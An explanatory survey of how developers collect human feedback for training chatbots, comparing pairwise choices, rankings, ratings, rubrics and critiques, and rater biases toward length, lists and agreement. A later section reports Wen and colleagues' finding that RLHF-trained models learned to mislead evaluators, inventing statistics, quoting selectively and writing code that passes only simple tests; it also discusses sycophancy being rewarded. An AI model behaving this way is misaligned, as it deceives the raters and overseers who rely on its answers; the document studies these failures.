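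Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise the more basic objection that a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs about the same score difference. In practice, developers can't even measure the win rate for most pairs, because preference data typically contains only one judgement of each.

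Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can be guaranteed to find the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another is slightly better on two other prompts, so the second model wins two of the three comparisons. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, the first model is far better, but the wins and losses don't show this.

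They therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Raters said that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. That test favours their method, since only the first model was trained on the kind of number being predicted. Raters also never had to pay, so the amounts may only roughly reflect what they value.

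A simpler way to record strength is to offer answers such as "much better" and "slightly better". *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Counting the degrees did not change how the models ranked, but offering them helped raters feel confident in their choices. The rankings came from averages over hundreds of prompts, where many differences cancel out. Degrees may still be useful in training, where one dangerous answer should perhaps count for more than several clumsy ones. However, raters differ in what they call "much better", and nobody knows how many "slightly better" ratings one "much better" is worth.

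### Ranking several answers

A rater can also rank several answers, as InstructGPT's raters did. Ranking K answers gives the K(K − 1)/2 pairs mentioned earlier, because the top answer beats K − 1 others, the next beats K − 2, and so on.

These pairs are not independent, however. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the ranking places A above C without any further judgement. Six separate comparisons among four answers could turn out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 ways to rank four answers. A rater who misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last gets eight of the 36 pairs wrong with that one mistake. A developer that treats those 36 pairs as 36 separate judgements will be too confident in its results. If they carry only as much information as nine separate judgements, the true standard error is twice the calculated one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs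 from one prompt in the same training batch.

Ranking can also make raters agree less. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, asked six trained raters at Google, who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries, to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. This took longer, and the raters agreed less even about which summary was best, with average kappa falling from 0.59 to 0.46. Kappa is a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The new task also came with an unfamiliar screen and a tool for highlighting words, so ranking may not have been the only cause. Over the last 100 judgements, kappa recovered to 0.52.

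In written feedback, all six raters called the highlighting tool useful, although one had never highlighted anything. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters may praise a tool to please their employer, so a developer choosing between formats should look at how raters use each one as well as what they say about it.

In *best-worst scaling*, the rater sees a small set of answers and marks only the best and the worst. With four answers, these two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs, all except the middle two. But ranking a large collection this way requires showing each item many times. By one estimate, it takes about 4.5 times as long in total as sorting the items into categories.

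### Scoring one answer on a scale or slider

In a rating task, a person scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 7. The developer stores one number per answer and can follow the average over time. Ratings also show when every answer to a prompt was poor, which comparisons would not show. When there are many answers, rating each one takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Five answers need five ratings but ten comparisons.

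The weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. One rater gives full marks to anything acceptable, while another saves them for something outstanding. Scores can also bunch together when most answers are good. When that happened, *Introspective X Training*, which used a language model to score training documents, switched to seven pairwise comparisons per document. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had each rater score two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so the rater would notice if one was much better and could score it much higher.

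A slider allows finer distinctions than seven buttons, but its starting position can influence the result. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared sliders with other scales by asking crowdworkers how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were. Ten people rated each review with each format. The slider and the seven-point scale both scored 0.74 out of 1 on the main measure of agreement, while a blank line on which people clicked anywhere scored 0.64. The slider was also the fastest. With only one rater per review, its scores came closest to a ranking the researchers had built from repeated best-worst choices. Using separate scales for positive and negative feelings took longer and lowered agreement.

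These results support sliders for judging how positive a review is, a fairly simple question. When the team used a slider to rate replies in short dialogues, the correlation between raters was only about 0.3. They did not try the other formats on the dialogues, so the low figure may be due to the task rather than the slider.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people give a higher score to the answer they would choose in a comparison. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the pairs and either chose one answer or called the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them.

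Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on roughly 60% of the pairs. In most of these conflicts, which made up 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The two formats picked opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs. The answers in conflicting pairs tended to be closer in quality than those in pairs where the formats agreed.

Since different people did the two tasks, some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between raters. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among the people making comparisons, they gave half a point if only one side said "equal". A single rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. The ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time when scored the same way. The 60% conflict may therefore reflect how hard these pairs were to judge as much as the difference in format. The format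 probably still has some effect, because combining three judgements should remove some of the noise. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring the same answers separately marked the dense one down heavily.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the evaluation format affects which model wins. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo produce about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, and trained one set of reward models on the ratings and another on the comparisons. For each new prompt, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and the system returned the one with the highest reward-model score. People judged these answers on 553 prompts against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

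When people compared answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with one based on ratings and 45.1% with one based on comparisons. When people scored the answers separately, ratings improved its win rate by 5 percentage points and comparisons by 4.3, a difference that could easily be chance with 553 prompts. It is safer to conclude that direct comparisons showed a lead of about six points for the comparison-based reward model and separate ratings did not. One likely reason is that ratings produce more ties, which count as half a win for each side and pull the result towards 50%.

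All these models are now old. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the judge, the conflict between formats fell to 50%. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 chatbots, but a later study of medical answers also found that the format can change which system is judged better.

### Marking the faulty passages

For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The raters judged half of the answers assigned to them as a whole and the other half sentence by sentence, with up to six highlighted sentences per answer. They used the same five-point scale for correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks.

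When the raters judged whole answers, they gave the physicians' answers an average correctness of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they judged sentence by sentence, the averages were 0.99 for the physicians, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers mistook length and elaboration for accuracy. The same people used both formats, unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so the format itself is more likely to have caused the change.

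Raters took almost twice as long to judge an answer sentence by sentence, though, averaging 460 seconds compared with 239 for judging it as a whole. Judging only three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer and gave results close to those from judging six. This works for estimating a chatbot's average accuracy, but a developer that wants to catch every dangerous sentence needs raters to judge all of them.

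Raters agreed more about correctness when they judged single sentences, with kappa rising from 0.74 to around 0.9. For relevance, agreement fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence that looks like a digression can still be part of a useful answer. Agreement about risks was low in both formats. Raters can highlight a false statement but not a missing warning. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks instead.

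The stored marks show a developer where an answer went wrong, which a single score can't do. They don't show whether the answer is coherent as a whole, or whether two sentences that are each correct on their own contradict each other.

### One overall question or several

A single question about overall quality leaves raters to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone or safety, and the developer never sees how they did it. Nvidia's first *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) therefore has separate ratings for the helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of each of its 37,120 answers. With a separate verbosity rating, a reward model can learn to recognise long answers without treating length as a sign of quality.

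HelpSteer2 used the same five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 4, but at least three raters judged each answer. At first they agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. Nvidia and its supplier then clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence should take earlier messages into account and how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. Kappa rose to 0.706 for helpfulness and 0.387 for coherence. The clearer guidelines don't account for all of the increase, because the team also removed unreliable raters and kept only the three judgements of each answer that agreed most. In total, it discarded about half of all judgements.

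Asking raters separate questions does not always produce different information. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so either one predicts about 89% of the variation in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, factual accuracy largely decides how helpful they are. Alternatively, raters may form one overall impression and repeat it on both scales. Verbosity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so that question did add information.

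Raters can also make more mistakes when they are asked about too many things at once. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowdworkers sorted app reviews by the aspect of quality they mentioned. When they had to consider every aspect at once, only 55% of their answers were correct, considerably worse than when the researchers split the task into two smaller steps. People who judge a chatbot using a long form may have similar trouble, although that task differs from sorting app reviews.

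When raters give an overall judgement, a charming answer can make up for a broken safety rule. DeepMind avoided this with its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as not to make threats and not to offer financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several possible next messages. The researchers trained different reward models on the two kinds of judgement and used both to improve the chatbot.

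Some of Sparrow's rules cover faults that raters might not otherwise penalise, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. The developer also learns which rule the chatbot broke, which an overall "unsafe" label does not show. After training, Sparrow broke the rule under test in 8% of the test conversations. But each conversation tests only one rule, so covering all 23 takes many conversations, and the raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues also stress that their list was not complete.

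A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a single answer. The rater marks each criterion as met or not met, and the developer stores the marks and often adds up points. Physicians, for example, have written rubrics for individual medical questions. A criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" can reveal an omission that would be hard to catch by marking sentences. A rubric gives no credit or penalty for anything its author did not think of. The total also depends on how many points the author gave each item, so ten small merits worth one point each can outweigh a fatal error worth five.

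### Writing a critique or a better answer

In a written critique, the rater explains in their own words what is wrong, which can reveal problems the form doesn't list. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people judged feedback on short stories and could add comments. They took a median of 82 seconds per item, and their comments averaged 56.5 characters, about ten words. A comment that short may name a fault but rarely has room to explain it. A person or another model then has to read and sort thousands of comments before the developer can count the problems.

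Raters can also correct the answer. Meta, for example, collected suggestions for better replies from people who talked to its chatbot BlenderBot 3. The developer can store the original and the new version as a pair and assume the new one is better. According to Shi and colleagues, people often prefer the edited version, and comparing the two shows exactly what changed. The method works less well when an answer needs to be completely different. A rewrite also doesn't show which changes mattered, so a corrected drug dose and a comma moved out of habit look equally important in the data. The result can only be as good as the rater's writing and knowledge, which makes this an expensive way to improve a chatbot that already writes better than most raters.

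### Wording, order, ties and reasons

Small choices on the form can change the replies. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to programming questions on seven qualities, including clarity and tone, and then gave an overall preference. They were asked to judge which answer suited a described user better, not which was correct. That is a reasonable way to study style, but a developer that later used the same preferences as a general measure of quality could reward pleasant explanations of faulty code. The names of the qualities also vary between projects. Gooding and colleagues cite a review that found more than 200 variations in the terms used in rater guidelines.

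Raters may also favour an answer because of where it appears. Developers usually shuffle the order, as Cohere did for Command A, which spreads the error evenly between the answers but doesn't remove it. Suppose a rater judges carefully 80% of the time and otherwise clicks on the left. A clearly better answer wins every time if it is always on the left, and 80% of the time if it is always on the right. With shuffling it wins 90% of the time, which still understates its lead. Bansal and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie when its two verdicts differed.

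A tie option saves raters from having to invent a preference, which is the risk Ghafouri and colleagues describe. How often raters use it seems to depend on the instructions. In the human comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, 31% ended up as "equal". In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters were to use "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary, and the first four raters listed chose it in 5 of 480 judgements. The two studies used different material, but such a large gap suggests that when ties are discouraged, raters record many of them as preferences, and these weak preferences look like firm ones.

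A rater might press a single "equal" button because they find two answers equally good or because they can't follow the chemistry in either, and the developer can't tell which. Only the first reason gives information about how the answers compare. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes an interface for comparing video clips that had separate keys for "tie" and "can't tell". Bansal and colleagues dropped ties when training reward models on comparisons, so the models could not learn from those ties that two answers were equally good.

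Some developers require a reason for each choice, as OpenAI does in Project Lily. *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support with 42,000 comparisons, asked raters to justify their preferences. Writing a reason makes it harder for raters to click through without reading, but it takes time and may push them towards qualities that are easy to put into words. Bansal and colleagues asked for explanations in a small sample but not in the main collection. In pilot tests, Bologna and colleagues asked for reasons only when a physician disagreed strongly with the others, which saves time but misses mistakes that several raters share.

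### Matching the format to the purpose

Pairwise comparisons are a sensible default for training on open-ended requests such as stories or advice, because raters find them easy and the Bradley-Terry model can use them directly. Degrees of preference are worth adding when some mistakes matter far more than others. Ranking makes most sense for short answers that a rater can keep in mind at once.

A developer needs ratings to find out whether its chatbot is good enough or has become worse since last month, because a new version can win every comparison and still be bad. Direct comparisons are probably better at detecting small differences between two versions, but it is still worth having people rate a sample of the answers separately. If the two formats favour different versions, the lead may be too small or too dependent on the question to justify a launch.

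Firm limits need a separate yes-or-no question about each rule, as with Sparrow. People who know the subject can best judge the factual accuracy of a long answer sentence by sentence, with a rubric for what the answer should have included. Critiques are most useful early, when the developer doesn't yet know what is going wrong, and rewrites are useful when raters can do the task better than the model.

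Developers can also combine formats. Cohere's raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5, could label common faults, and then chose between the two answers. Raters spend much of their time reading, so another question about the same text can add little to the overall burden, as the extra 6–10% for Whitfill and Slocum's payment question suggests. But the replies are not independent, because a rater who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to prefer the 3.

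## Where raters' judgements go wrong and what helps

Whatever format a developer chooses, it needs raters who would give roughly the same answer if asked again. *Repeat consistency* is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item twice. Developers can seldom look this figure up because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, widely used preference datasets rarely contain an answer that the same person judged twice.

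### The same rater, asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their judgements. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and, for each one, compared an answer that drew on personal details from their past chats with one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

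Ten participants are too few for firm conclusions. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 79%, but it is probably wider because each person made several comparisons. The 15-point gap between strong and weak preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Some of the 24 mismatches may also be mild, since participants could switch to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

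However, the conditions favoured consistency, because participants judged answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. A paid rater who compares two similar answers to a stranger's question may well be less consistent. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences. This gives cleaner data but removes the close cases that matter when a developer has to choose between two good versions.

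Raters' consistency with their own earlier scores varies a lot with the task. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored sections of 50 research papers twice and ranked them in nearly the same order both times, with a correlation of 0.891. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent, at 0.952, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated the same images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, and most changes were to a neighbouring score.

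Raters can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people judge how similar two answers were, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order. Their judgements were highly stable, but different raters agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning. Consistency on repeated pairs therefore can't show whether raters understood the question the same way.

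### Settled preferences or replies made up on the spot

Raters in the memory study agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which could happen for very different reasons. Leaving ties aside, suppose that raters prefer one answer in every pair but record the wrong one 20% of the time. They would agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Raters who have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest would also agree with themselves in 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of cases. The developer can recover the first group's preferences by collecting more judgements, but the second group has no preference to recover on most pairs.

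Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters may make up a view on the spot. They base this partly on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people asked the same political questions at different times often answered almost at random. Survey researchers attribute such answers to people's wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases people do form a preference, but only when asked, using whichever considerations come to mind.

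To test this on preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of chats in which people scored answers on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, and classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably find that answer balanced on one day and evasive on another.

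They also used PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

These examples don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had already picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Of all 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person in PRISM, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by 15 points or more, and the 25 cases without a preference make up less than 4%. The typical rater was inconsistent on more than half of their own pairs, which is compatible with the overall 20% only if raters with many pairs were much more consistent than those with few. The researchers also inferred the label "no preference"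 from the content. Someone who drags a slider carelessly could produce the same scores but might still choose consistently between two answers.

The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that training doesn't need every judgement to be stable. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference, which a reward model can learn from, and random slips cancel out over thousands of judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the preference is real but weak. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) supports the reply up to a point. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing some choices at random. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

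But errors cancel out only if they don't lean in one direction. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices where the two answers were closest, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. That test is harsher than reality, because unsure raters would get only about half of the close pairs wrong. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether leaving these raters out would produce a better reward model.

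The paper title *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* might suggest a broader claim than the evidence supports. Raters' choices seem dependable enough to train on when one answer is clearly better, but much less so on close calls and contested values. A developer can check how dependable its own data is, at little cost, by showing each rater a few items again.

Asking raters for reasons is a weaker check than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between answers and then explain each choice on a new page. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

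This result means that a fluent justification, such as the ones OpenAI requires in Project Lily, is poor evidence of what led the rater to choose. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the new page didn't show the two answers together, people had little reason to distrust it, and some of their explanations fitted the answer they had really picked.

### How raters read before they choose

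de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read. They blurred 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, so that the 300 participants had to move the mouse over the text to reveal it. Three people judged each pair.

Participants reread some of the text in 54% of the comparisons. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%, so they seem to have been confirming a choice more often than reconsidering the other answer. They also skipped more words in rejected answers, mostly near the end. Raters who judge an answer by its opening may miss a correct and useful final paragraph or an error further down.

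Raters who reread text were more likely to agree with the others, and those who went back and forth between the two answers were less likely to. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). Hard pairs probably cause both slow reading and disagreement, so developers shouldn't treat time spent as a measure of care. Raters who covered more of the text didn't agree more often. Reading through a small moving window is unnatural, so people may skip more or less in an ordinary layout. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which would at least make raters read to the end.

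Volunteers have even less reason to read carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some users may vote without reading both answers, or may favour a model because it replies faster. The paper argues that this doesn't invalidate the data, since people also skim in everyday use. That is a fair defence if the developer wants to know what users like at first glance, but not if it wants to know which answer is correct.

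### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

Raters often favour longer answers, but a longer answer may also contain more useful information. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by having practising lawyers compare legal documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less thorough, precise and willing to take a position. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality version in 66.9% of comparisons, but that version was also the longer one in 99.3% of them.

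The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker versions to be longer than the best one. Twelve lawyers returned to judge 300 of these new pairs. The best version had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

To estimate how much of the original lead came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the effect of quality and L the effect of length, in percentage points, then:

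50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20-point lead. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 6% to 57% for quality's share. The rewritten documents may have contained more analysis as well as more words, in which case the lawyers were partly right to prefer them.

Experiments with padding suggest that people don't simply reward length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as wordiness, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, they slightly preferred the answers without the exaggerated feature, while reward models tended to prefer those with it. The two studies are compatible if raters like longer answers because these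 usually contain more content, but notice when the extra words add nothing.

In ordinary preference data, longer answers have a moderate advantage that grows with the difference in length. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of coming top by 1.15, after accounting for several other traits. An answer 500 characters longer than an otherwise equal rival would have about twice the odds, so it would win 67% of the time instead of 50%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were slightly longer on average, but the lengths of preferred and rejected answers overlapped so much that length alone couldn't predict which answer people had chosen.

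Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at formatting in 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists were probably the best way to present the material, so we can't attribute the whole preference to bias. But a reward model trained on such data can learn to favour lists even where they are unsuitable, such as in a letter of condolence.

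A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) for the finding that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. In the PRISM-X chats, opinionated answers had only a small advantage, with 1.07 times the odds of coming top. But an answer can be confident without being opinionated, for example when it states a false date with complete confidence.

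Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. They also found that training a chatbot on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In PRISM-X, more sycophantic answers had 1.18 times the odds of coming top.

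Blatant flattery seems to work less well on people. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers in which one told the user how insightful their question was, and people chose that one only about half of the time. They were judging replies to opinions that a model had written, so the flattery was not aimed at them. Users may react differently when the flattery is about their own opinions, which is one reason to be careful with thumbs-up data of the kind OpenAI used before its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

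### Answers that raters can't check

A developer can often detect a bias towards longer answers by measuring answer length. The problem is harder when an answer is wrong and the rater can't tell. Training then rewards the model for whatever made the answer convincing.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct decisions. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether these came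 from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments in the same task. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This imitated how students in a pilot study checked programs. The programming result therefore comes from training on a stand-in for human approval.

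| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' decisions that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). After the model had trained on judgements of the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance and were wrong 58.5% of the time.

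After training, the models were better at defending mistakes. The reading model had sometimes argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow. Some of its faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a student had written, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

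Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, which means the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also rewarded a version of the model for actual rather than apparent correctness, and it misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the model was rewarded for, not reinforcement learning itself.

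Only ten students took part in the programming task, and the models were small even when the study appeared, so the exact rates probably don't apply to chatbots in 2026. But there is little reason to think the problem has gone away, because people now ask chatbots harder questions and raters are less able to check the answers.

### More time and better ways to check

The passages in the reading task were about 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes. Evaluators had the passage in front of them but only three minutes to use it. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so readers with enough time could evidently work them out. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how many errors their evaluators would have avoided with 15 minutes each.

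Evaluators accepted a much larger share of the chatbot's wrong answers after it was trained with the task-specific reward model than before, even though that reward model was trained on careful judgements made without a time limit. A reward model only approximates such judgements, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the difference.

Extra time helps raters only if they can use it in a way that would reveal the error. The students wrote a few simple tests per program, while the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem. Giving the students the full set would have helped far more than another ten minutes with their own tests. For factual answers, a developer can give raters the relevant passage instead of the whole source, as long as someone other than the chatbot picks it. Wen and colleagues found that their reading model quoted selectively to support wrong answers.

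Changing the question or training the raters can also help, although it changes what the developer measures. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people to judge by a particular rule made their choices follow that rule more closely, but rewording the question had a less dependable effect. The experiments used tasks with sequences of decisions rather than chats, but the results show that a developer partly shapes the preferences it collects.

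### Specialist raters

To compare legal documents, Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience and let them skip tasks outside their field. They estimate the lawyers' 242 hours of work were worth about $48,500, although many worked for free.

Even so, the lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues about which quality level was better only 66.2% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the documents, which lowers that figure. More experienced lawyers were not clearly better at comparing documents. The lawyers also preferred long documents, as the rewritten pairs showed. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues likewise seem to have mistaken elaboration for accuracy when they judged whole answers.

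Neither study gives much evidence of how many serious mistakes specialists catch. The legal documents differed in thoroughness and precision, but the researchers did not add false citations or remove clauses to see whether the lawyers would notice. A developer that hires specialists to catch errors should plant some and count how many the specialists find, because agreement between them won't reveal an error they all miss.

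### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can also write rubrics for raters to apply. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, uses rubrics to grade medical answers. Rubrics should protect against errors that come from a general impression, since a rater who has to check whether an answer mentions a drug interaction is less likely to be swayed by its tone.

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with pairwise choices by having the same lawyers use each method on different tasks. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each of the 30 tasks, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics gave points for content, structure and style, and deducted points for invented or irrelevant material.

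The pairwise choices were much better than the rubrics at putting the three quality levels in the intended order. On a measure that equals 1 when the order is exactly right and −1 when it is reversed, they averaged 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics. At the median pace, comparing all three pairs took less than six minutes, while scoring the three documents with a rubric took about 14. About three quarters of the time, documents of different quality received the same points on a rubric criterion.

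The length problem weakens this result considerably. After correcting for length, Yang and colleagues estimate that the best version would win 57.0% of pairwise comparisons. Uncorrected rubric scores favoured the higher-quality document 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and length may have raised the rubric figure too, but the true advantage of pairwise choices could be small. The instructions to the model may also have improved qualities that these rubrics didn't cover.

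Rubrics remain useful when the developer needs to know why an answer failed. From a lost comparison alone, the developer can't tell whether the answer left out a deadline or had a dull introduction. Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained with rubrics did better at following instructions, and in medicine and science, than models trained on preferences or overall scores. A rubric that is poor at ranking three competent documents might still be good at catching serious omissions.

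The memory study combined the two methods by deriving a rubric from people's choices. A language model read small batches of choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. It then merged similar criteria, which in one run produced twelve, including whether the answer made unjustified personal assumptions. The researchers set the weight of each criterion to match the choices. On the 291 strong preferences, this method predicted what people chose 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model without the rubric. Experts could review criteria found this way and remove any that only reflect a bias, such as one that rewards having more headings.

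### Critiques written by a model

Another approach is to have a language model list possible faults for raters to consider. The rater still makes the decision but no longer has to find every problem alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) applies this idea to computer code with OpenAI's CriticGPT. A critique is easiest to use when the rater can verify it, for instance when it includes an input that makes the program crash.

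Wen and colleagues note that most research on helping raters, including work on critiques, has not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that finds ordinary bugs may miss the ones that survive training. If it checks programs with the same few simple tests the students used, it will also miss the bugs of a model that has learned to pass those tests.

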